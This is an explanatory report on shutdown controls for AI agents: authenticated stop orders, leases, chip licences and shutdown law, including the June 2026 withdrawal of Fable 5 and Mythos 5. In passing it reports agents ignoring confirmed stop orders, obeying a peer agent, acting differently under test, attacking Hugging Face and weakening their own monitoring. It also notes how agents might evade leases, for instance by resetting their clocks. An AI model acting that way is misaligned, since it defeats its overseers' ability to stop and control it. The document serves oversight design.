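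The harness should check whether a stop order is genuine, because a model may confirm that it is and then carry on, as some did in Biyani and colleagues' tests. Once the harness receives a valid stop order, it can stop passing on the model's actions. It also ignores a stop order in an email, even if the order would convince the model. Prompt injection could still misdirect an agent in other ways, such as by getting it to send a payment.

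Signatures wouldn't have stopped the July agents from taking orders from one another. One coordinating agent sent hundreds of assignments over the message board, and nine of 30 randomly sampled agents had received work that traced back to it. The agents developed their own conventions, including HOLD, VETO and STOP. METR suggests that agents may have taken such messages for instructions. To prevent this, a developer would have to train agents to give no authority to unsigned messages from their peers, or keep them from exchanging messages at all.

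#### Several people, and regular drills

Requiring approval from several people protects against a stolen key or a rogue employee, but it can delay a stop. Suppose five people hold keys and each has an 80% chance of answering within ten minutes. The chance that enough of them answer in time is 99.97% if any one can order a stop, but 94% if three must agree. It therefore makes sense to let one person stop one agent, and to require several for rarer and more dangerous steps, such as switching off a monitor or halting thousands of agents at once.

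Drills show whether a stop works in practice. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for software developers, describes a service that can stop a customer's agent automatically. Its alerts include a field for whether the request was paused, but "true" means only that OpenAI registered the block, not that the agent stopped. The service also monitors some kinds of request it can't stop automatically. A customer who has never tried a stop could easily first learn about these gaps during an emergency.

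A few successful drills are weak evidence that a stop control works. A control that fails 22% of the time would still pass 12 monthly drills in a row about one year in 20. But an operator can test far more often than monthly. A company can halt a hundred working agents when demand is low, count the ones still running and then restart them all, whereas the Air Force can't practise on an armed missile in flight. The drill should include agents doing ordinary work, because a model may behave better when it recognises a test. Such a drill might also have found the model version that OpenAI missed until 29 July.

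### Leases

All these defences protect a stop order that still has to reach the agent. A lease doesn't require one. The agent may act only while it has a current permission, so the operator stops it by not renewing, and blocking the channel no longer keeps it running.

Suppose an agent renews its lease every five minutes, ordinary network faults lose 1% of renewals, and the agent halts after three misses in a row. If someone cuts it off just after a renewal, it runs for another 15 minutes. If they cut it off just before one, it runs for about ten. The number of agents that halt by mistake each day is roughly

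N × (1,440 / m) × qᵏ

where N is the number of agents, m the minutes between renewals, q the chance of losing a renewal, and k the number of misses that triggers a halt. With 10,000 agents this is 10,000 × 288 × 0.01³, or about three a day. A single agent would halt by mistake about once in nine and a half years.

| Halt after | Longest run once cut off | False halts among 10,000 agents |
|---|---|---|
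| 1 miss | 5 minutes | 28,800 a day |
| 2 misses | 10 minutes | About 290 a day |
| 3 misses | 15 minutes | About 3 a day |
| 4 misses | 20 minutes | About 1 every five weeks |

Based on the formula, an operator can apparently stop agents quickly and still have few false halts. If agents renew every minute and halt after five missed renewals, an agent that is cut off runs for at most five minutes, and the whole fleet has about one false halt every two years.

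That estimate is too optimistic because the formula assumes that renewals fail independently. An attacker who floods the renewal server with traffic can make them all fail together, so after one miss the chance of another is 100% instead of 1%. With five-minute renewals, the first agents halt after ten minutes and all 10,000 have halted after 15. If failures were independent, the chance of every agent missing a given set of three renewals would be 1 in 10 to the power of 60,000.

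An ordinary crash does the same damage. A single 15-minute outage halts 10,000 agents, nearly ten times as many as random faults halt in a year. The one-minute scheme is more vulnerable to outages, since one lasting five minutes halts everything.

A lease therefore halts the system even if an attacker blocks the stop command, but it also lets anyone who can jam the channel stop the system, as positive control did with bombers. The attacker doesn't need a key. An operator can run several renewal servers on separate networks and let any of them renew a lease, which makes jamming harder but gives a thief more places to steal a renewal key. The operator can also vary the grace period by agent. An agent that can move money might halt after 15 minutes, and one that summarises reports after a day.

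Something outside the agent has to enforce the lease. If the agent's own computer keeps the time, an agent that controls the computer could set the clock back. It is safer for the bank, the mailbox and the database to refuse any request without a current lease. Every copy of the agent then loses access when the lease runs out, even if the operator doesn't know the copy exists. An agent that starts helpers should not be able to give them leases that outlast its own.

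### Licences for AI chips

Leases on accounts don't stop someone from running an open-weight model on their own computers, so some researchers would put the lease in the chip. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) describes a version for existing chips that requires only new firmware, the built-in software that controls a chip. A regulator signs a licence, a small file that allows one chip to run for a set number of clock cycles. Petrie's example is 10¹⁵ cycles, which lasts about a week at 1.7 billion cycles a second. The chip then stops computing until it receives another licence.

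Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, explains that a chip should stop by default because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to one that is shielded, offline and in an unknown place. The paper's design builds thousands of small security circuits into each chip. Each circuit controls an essential function, generates a random number and waits for a licence, which is a signed reply to that number. A licence for an old number doesn't work, so nobody can reuse it. An attacker would have to defeat most of the circuits without breaking the chip, whereas attackers usually need to find only one weakness.

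Each circuit needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would use only 0.5% of the 80 billion on Nvidia's H100 AI chip. The bigger obstacle is time. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that new hardware takes years to design and manufacture, and longer still to displace older chips. Petrie estimates that firmware could arrive within a year, but it is easier to attack. If the manufacturer signed a faulty release, owners could keep exploiting the fault by not installing the correction. Owners might also save up licences. Someone with ten unused one-week licences could keep running for ten weeks after the regulator stopped issuing them.

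Chip licences would also stop a chip slowly. Petrie suggests making them valid for days, so that a broken network connection doesn't halt legitimate work. If a regulator stopped renewing one-week licences, a chip would run for another three and a half days on average. The main attack on Hugging Face lasted less than three days. Licences are therefore better suited to disabling stolen chips or ending a long, dangerous training run than to stopping an agent that is doing damage now.

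The licensing keys would be an obvious target. A thief could issue unlimited licences, and destroying every copy of the keys would permanently disable the chips. Backups protect against that loss, but each one is another copy that could be stolen. Petrie would require several parties to approve a licence and would use different keys for different batches of chips, much as Frankel would have stored codes in groups.

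Sharing authority in this way lets a minority of regulators decide the outcome. If six of nine regulators must sign each licence, any four can halt the chips by refusing to sign. If the chips instead ran until six regulators agreed to disable them, any four could keep a dangerous system running. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes the main objection to remote disabling as political, because whoever controls it has power over every country that depends on the chips. Researchers have proposed sharing that control among countries, but nobody has worked out the details.

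Nvidia, which makes most of its money from such chips, objects on security grounds. Its *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* calls kill switches "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". This is close to General Power's fear that an enemy could disable every missile at once, and Nvidia's commercial interest doesn't make it wrong. But the H100 already runs only firmware with an approved signature, so anyone who stole the signing key could write malicious firmware that the chip would accept. Licences are still more dangerous in one respect, because malicious firmware has to reach each chip, while chips everywhere would halt if the licensing system stopped issuing licences.

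The US Congress has been considering a milder measure, the Chip Security Act, which would require companies to verify the location of advanced chips to prevent smuggling. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which defends the bill on behalf of its supporters, stresses that the bill forbids kill switches. The chip industry's trade association called the tracking requirements "potentially infeasible", but Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says that Nvidia's staff privately told him they could implement them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Even if Foster is right, checking where a chip is doesn't require giving anyone control over it, so the feasibility of tracking is little evidence about whether an off-switch would be safe.

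### What a false halt costs

Frankel's critics feared forged stops because losing the missiles could mean losing a war. The inequality that weighed a missile's destruct link put the loss from a forged stop at 100 million lives. Most AI agents do work that can wait, so a forged stop would usually do far less harm. Suppose an attacker halts 10,000 programming agents for two hours, and each does $20 worth of work an hour. The attack would cost $400,000. Even if that happened every year, the stop control would be worth having as long as it prevented more than $400,000 of damage a year.

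Restarting a stopped agent also takes time. OpenAI's monitoring service can flag legitimate work, and customers have no general way to resume a conversation that the service has stopped. Somebody has to check what the agent had already changed and then begin again. Doing this is a nuisance with one agent and could take days with 10,000, so a company that wants its staff to use the off-switch readily should make restarting easy.

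The old objection applies again when people depend on the agent from minute to minute. Nvidia points out that its chips are already in medical scanners, air-traffic radar systems and city traffic controls. Suppose 100 hospitals use the same company's agents to assign beds and check drug doses, and once a year an agent goes wrong at one of them. A stop control that works every time prevents harm at one hospital a year. If a forged stop would do as much harm at each of the 100 hospitals, one forgery per century would cancel the benefit. The harm to patients would also be greater than this estimate, because a hospital in trouble normally sends patients to its neighbours, which would be in trouble too.

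Giving each hospital its own key would help a great deal. A thief with one key could then halt the agents at only one hospital, and forgeries would have to happen about once a year to cancel the benefit. If the hospitals used leases, they would also need separate renewal servers, because jamming a shared server could still halt the agents at every hospital.

An attacker also chooses when to trigger the stop. A random fault is unlikely to halt the agents that defend a company's network during the few minutes when someone is breaking in, but an intruder who can forge a stop command will halt them just before breaking in. If agents balance an electricity grid, an enemy would try to halt them on the coldest evening of the year.

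Slowing a system down may do less harm than stopping it. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) proposes chips that can reduce the performance of selected work by degrees, and *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests that a chip with an expired licence could run at reduced capacity. A hospital's scheduling agent might still be useful at half speed, but a self-driving car might not react in time. Slowing an agent also might not prevent it from deleting a database, because that takes very little computing power.

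If an AI system does work that can't stop, something else has to take over when it is shut down. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) gives driving as an example of a task that a shutdown must pass to a specialised system. In a hospital, the substitute might be a simpler program, or nurses with a paper list. But the substitute gets worse if nobody uses it. Nurses who have not assigned beds by hand for two years will be slow at it, and the hospital may have cut the staff who used to do the job. A false halt that would have caused an hour of confusion when the agent was new could by then lead to deaths.

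## Who may order an AI system shut down, and what does the law require?

A company may shut down its own AI system whenever it likes. Few laws require it to keep the ability to do so, and fewer specify when a government may order a shutdown. The United States has no federal statute on the subject, but in June 2026 its government used an export law to take two of the world's most capable models out of use within hours.

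### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On Friday 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter barring foreign nationals from its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The bar also applied inside the United States and covered Anthropic's own non-citizen staff (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so late that evening it switched both models off for everyone. Guessing users' nationality would have been risky, because a wilful breach of the export rules can lead to up to 20 years in prison.

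Both models were unavailable worldwide for 18 days, according to Rasser's *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (2026). Outlook Business' *US Lifts Export Ban on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* (2026) and Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman's *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (2026) describe how access returned in stages.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
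| 12 June | The letter arrives, and Anthropic disables both models for all users |
| 16 June | Bloomberg publishes the letter |
| 23 June | A legal technology company sues the government |
| 26 June | The government lets some "trusted" American organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | Anthropic announces that the department has lifted the controls |
| 1 July | Anthropic begins restoring access |

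The government gave no public reason at first. According to Anthropic, officials were worried about a reported way of *jailbreaking* the models, or getting around their safeguards against misuse. The company considered the flaws minor and common to other developers' models. *Anthropic Calls U.S. Order to Suspend Access to Fable 5 and Mythos* (2026) quotes the company calling the order a "misunderstanding". The department lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed to additional safeguards.

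The order worked quickly and completely as a recall because Anthropic ran every copy of the two models itself. The developer of an open-weight model could not have complied. But the order went well beyond the government's stated aim of excluding foreigners, since American hospitals and software firms also lost access. To block only foreign users, Anthropic would have needed to build a way to identify them before the letter came.

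### The legal basis

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it now needs a licence for a certain kind of export. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) explains that the department uses such letters fairly regularly, for example to stop sales of chip-making equipment to particular Chinese buyers, but had never used one this broadly.

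Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains why the legal theory is doubtful. Under the export rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. The order therefore depends on the idea that someone who gets an answer from Fable has received the technology behind it. But the user never sees the model's weights, design or source code. The department itself has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules, and it wrote in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release.

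The government's best reply is to point to *distillation*, in which a rival sends a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. If enough answers can reproduce the model, giving them may count as releasing it. But under the same rules, giving a foreigner in the United States *object code*, the form of a program that a computer runs, doesn't count as releasing technology, even though a patient engineer can work back from object code to the source code.

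The letter cited a regulation about military intelligence users in a defined set of countries, including Russia and China, but applied it to foreign nationals from every country. It did not explain what military intelligence work the models made possible.

The textual argument against the order looks strong, but it made no difference in June. Anthropic obeyed at once, and Congress has exempted most export control decisions from the usual court review of agency decisions. The lawsuit of 23 June challenged the legal theory behind the order, but the department lifted the controls a week later, and no ruling on the question has been found so far.

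### What the critics objected to

Many critics cared more about how the government had used its power than about the definition of an export. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, argued that the United States has enormous power over frontier AI but no coherent legal framework for when to use it, according to Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026). Earlier in June, an executive order had expressly ruled out mandatory licensing of new models. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* called the letter the same preclearance regime the order had disclaimed, with even less process.

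The choice of Anthropic as the target made matters worse. In February the president had told federal agencies to stop using the company's models after it refused to drop contract terms against domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. Nobody has shown that the June order was a reprisal, but outsiders cannot rule that out, because the order came in a secret letter to a single company, with no published standard. *Trump Administration Veers from the Rule of Law* (Frazier, 2026) treats the episode as a case of arbitrary power.

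Others doubt that the order could achieve much. Sherman (2026), in *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control*, notes that export controls have historically worked far worse on software and data than on physical goods. Cody (2026), in *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold*, adds that comparable capabilities remained available elsewhere. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) identifies a drawback abroad, where customers had just learned that Washington could cut them off overnight.

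The rules have not become much clearer since. In early August the administration reportedly finished a "voluntary framework" for frontier models but declined to publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). Conner (2026) notes in *The Many Open Questions* that it is still unclear even which models the framework covers.

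### Rules that call for an off-switch

The best-known shutdown duty is in Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which covers *high-risk* systems, such as those that screen job applicants or help run a power grid. The people overseeing such a system must be able to interrupt it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that halts it "in a safe state". The duty was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. Amendments that EU lawmakers negotiated in 2026 move the date to 2 December 2027 for most high-risk uses and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

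The Act also lets officials order a recall, which it defines to include disabling a system that customers already have. National authorities can demand one for a system that presents a risk, and the company has at most 15 working days to carry it out. For general-purpose models like Fable, the European Commission can request a restriction, withdrawal or recall, and can fine a provider that doesn't comply.

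The US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons, as revised in January 2023, requires clear procedures for trained operators to activate and deactivate a weapon's functions. It also adopts the department's principle that people must be able to disengage or deactivate deployed AI that behaves in unintended ways. It is the only one of these texts written with a hostile opponent in mind, and it requires designers to include protection against tampering and testers to try the weapon against an adversary who adapts.

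In 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers to be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown" of any model that cost more than $100 million to train. A full shutdown meant stopping the model's training and every copy under the developer's control. Operators of large computing clusters would have needed a similar ability to cut off a customer.

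Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced a federal bill, the *AI Kill Switch Act*, in July 2026. It would apply to companies that earn at least $500 million a year from AI systems whose computing cost over $100 million. These companies would have to be able to stop a model from running, cut off users' access to it, suspend particular accounts, and shut the model down altogether.

| Rule | Who must be able to stop it | How fast | Resulting state | Testing and protection |
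|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | The people overseeing a high-risk system | No time given | A safe state | General duties on testing and cybersecurity |
| Directive 3000.09 | Trained operators | No time given | Weapon functions deactivated | Realistic tests and anti-tamper measures |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Developers and large computing clusters | "Promptly" | Training and all controlled copies stopped | Cybersecurity and yearly outside audits |
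| AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | Large AI companies | "As soon as practicable" after an order | Model stopped, weights and records kept | Government audit after an order |

None of them sets a time limit in seconds or minutes, although an agent can delete a company's database in nine seconds. Leaving out a limit is defensible in a general law, since a hospital and an advertising agency need different ones, but it leaves the hardest engineering question to the company. None of them deals specifically with forged stop orders either. The kill switch bill would add the Secretary of Homeland Security as a new sender of stop orders, but it would not require a way to authenticate the Secretary's orders. The bill's audit comes only after an order, so a company might first try its shutdown in a real emergency.

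### How an emergency order would work

Under the AI Kill Switch Act, a shutdown would go through these steps:

1. A *covered incident* occurs. Examples are interference with a lawful shutdown, concealment from a monitor, loss of control, or unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million of damage.
2. The Secretary consults the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, then orders action proportionate to the incident.
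3. The company carries out the order, preserves the model's weights and records, tells users as far as practicable, and confirms that it has complied.
4. The government checks by audit or inspection and reports to Congress.
5. The company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider and 60 days to go to a federal appeals court.

The order stays in force during the first of these appeals. If the Secretary doesn't answer within five days, the company loses that appeal, so the default is to leave the system off. That makes sense if the danger is real, but a mistaken order could keep a model switched off for a week before anyone had to explain it.

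The bill counts an incident only if it happens outside "structured testing". The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July were taking a test, so their attack might not count. A lawyer could argue that the exception ended once they left the controlled environment, but the bill's wording doesn't settle this. The two agents that weakened their own monitoring in October were doing routine programming, so their offence would more clearly count, though it was much smaller.

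A company that defied an order could be fined up to $20 million a day. That is nearly 15 times the daily revenue of a business that only just meets the revenue threshold. For a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, it is about 15% of daily revenue, possibly less than the shutdown would cost. The Secretary can also ask the Attorney General to go to court, and the prospect of a lawsuit would give the larger company a stronger reason to comply than the fine.

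Congress has not passed the bill. Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reported that lawmakers had not agreed on any federal framework for AI.

### State laws that stop at disclosure

The frontier AI laws that states have passed mostly require companies to publish information and report incidents. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical incidents, usually within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. Neither law requires developers to be able to shut a model down. Illinois's SB 315 is similar but adds annual independent audits from 2028.

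SB 53 could still require an off-switch indirectly, but only for developers that promise one. A developer can face a penalty for breaking its own published framework, so a company that commits there to keeping a working shutdown control has to keep one.

Montana's Right to Compute Act of 2025 requires operators of AI that controls critical infrastructure to write a reasonable risk management policy after deploying the system. A careful operator would include a shutdown plan in the policy, but the law doesn't require one. Early versions would have required a way to disable the AI and return the infrastructure to human control.

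California may soon go further. In September 2026, Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety rules, reviving the kill switch from the bill he had vetoed (Kuang, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, 2026). The resulting recommendations came out on 18 November. They would let the state order an immediate shutdown of a dangerous model in an emergency, and they call for independent testing throughout training and deployment (Newsroom America, *Newsom Unveils Plan for Emergency AI Shutdown Powers and Mandatory Safety Standards*, 2026). They are not yet law, but Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has pledged to move quickly on legislation in January (Newsroom America, *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action*, 2026).

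### What companies and governments have promised

Developers' public commitments mostly concern the decision to build or release a model. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below thresholds they had set. Google DeepMind's safety framework, revised in September 2025, does address models that might interfere with people's ability to shut them down. Under OpenAI's new rule on severe alerts, staff are expected to pause an activity they can't clear within an hour. That is closer to a commitment on running systems, but it covers the company's own work and not its customers' agents.

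In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that would also act mainly before release. It would let the government block risky training and would put outside evaluators inside the laboratories. Evaluators might notice a misbehaving agent sooner, which would help with the first step toward a stop order.

Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen the same month. In its account of the talks, China called for keeping AI "always under human control". The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America reported that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. Even a written promise would not ensure that a system could be shut down, because a human can decide to launch a weapon that nobody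 can stop afterwards, such as a ballistic missile.

### Should the law require an off-switch?

In a statement published by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, supporters say no law guarantees that the companies building the most powerful models can shut one down when it slips out of control. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network argues there that cars can go fast because they have brakes, and that developers who can stop their agents will win customers. If he is right, companies will build good controls even without a legal requirement, but the people an agent harms are often not its developer's customers. Services Australia, for example, had no contract with OpenAI through which to demand a better off-switch.

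The oldest objection to a shutdown mandate is that it would end open release, because no developer can shut down a model on other people's computers. Lawmakers have largely answered this by limiting the duty. SB 1047 covered only copies under the developer's control, and the AI Kill Switch Act covers companies that offer a model through a hosted service or something similar. These limits leave a large gap, since a shutdown order would not cover a dangerous open-weight model. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work on such models, but only at the right chokepoints. A mandate could also widen the gap if customers who fear a government shutdown move to models that nobody can withdraw.

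Government abuse is a more serious worry after June. A president who dislikes a company could use a safety power to punish it, or threaten to. The reply is that the government has already used such a power without a safety statute, so a law with defined triggers, reports to Congress and a right of appeal would restrain it. Anthropic objected to the order but said the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process.

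That reply depends on how well the triggers are defined. The AI Kill Switch Act defines loss of control as a system pursuing a goal its developer or operator didn't intend, and lists altering safety restrictions without permission as an example. Agents do small things of that kind often enough that an unfriendly Secretary could probably find a covered incident at any large developer. The main protection would then be the requirement that an order be proportionate, and that protection would be stronger if a judge had to confirm a shutdown within a day or two.

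A legal off-switch might also reassure people more than it should. Ji, Feldgoise and colleagues (2026), in *AI Kill Switches*, explain that different incidents need different switches, and that the developer may not control the right one. Blocking an account may be enough to stop a criminal using a commercial model. Stopping an agent that has escaped unnoticed may require several companies to act together. Before giving an order, officials have to know where the incident comes from, which measure would stop it with the least disruption, whom to call, and how to check that it worked. In July, Hugging Face didn't know whose agents were attacking it, and OpenAI took days to find out they were its own.

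Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, likewise find it dangerously unclear who would use a kill switch, what it would shut off and when. These are good reasons to reject a law that merely demands a kill switch, but weaker reasons to have no law, because companies and officials can work out most of the answers in advance with a register of who controls what, contacts who can be reached at night, and regular drills.

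A broad shutdown can itself cause harm, and the bill partly addresses this. Its rules would have to account for disruption to critical infrastructure, and regulators would consider graduated measures such as slowing a model, disabling one capability, or moving dependent services to an older version. Rasser also argues for steps between doing nothing and a full shutdown. As the June order shows, a regulator can ask for a narrow measure only if the company has already built it, and separating users by nationality or purpose means collecting more information about them. Some customers would reasonably object, and lawmakers would have to decide how much privacy to give up for a more precise switch.
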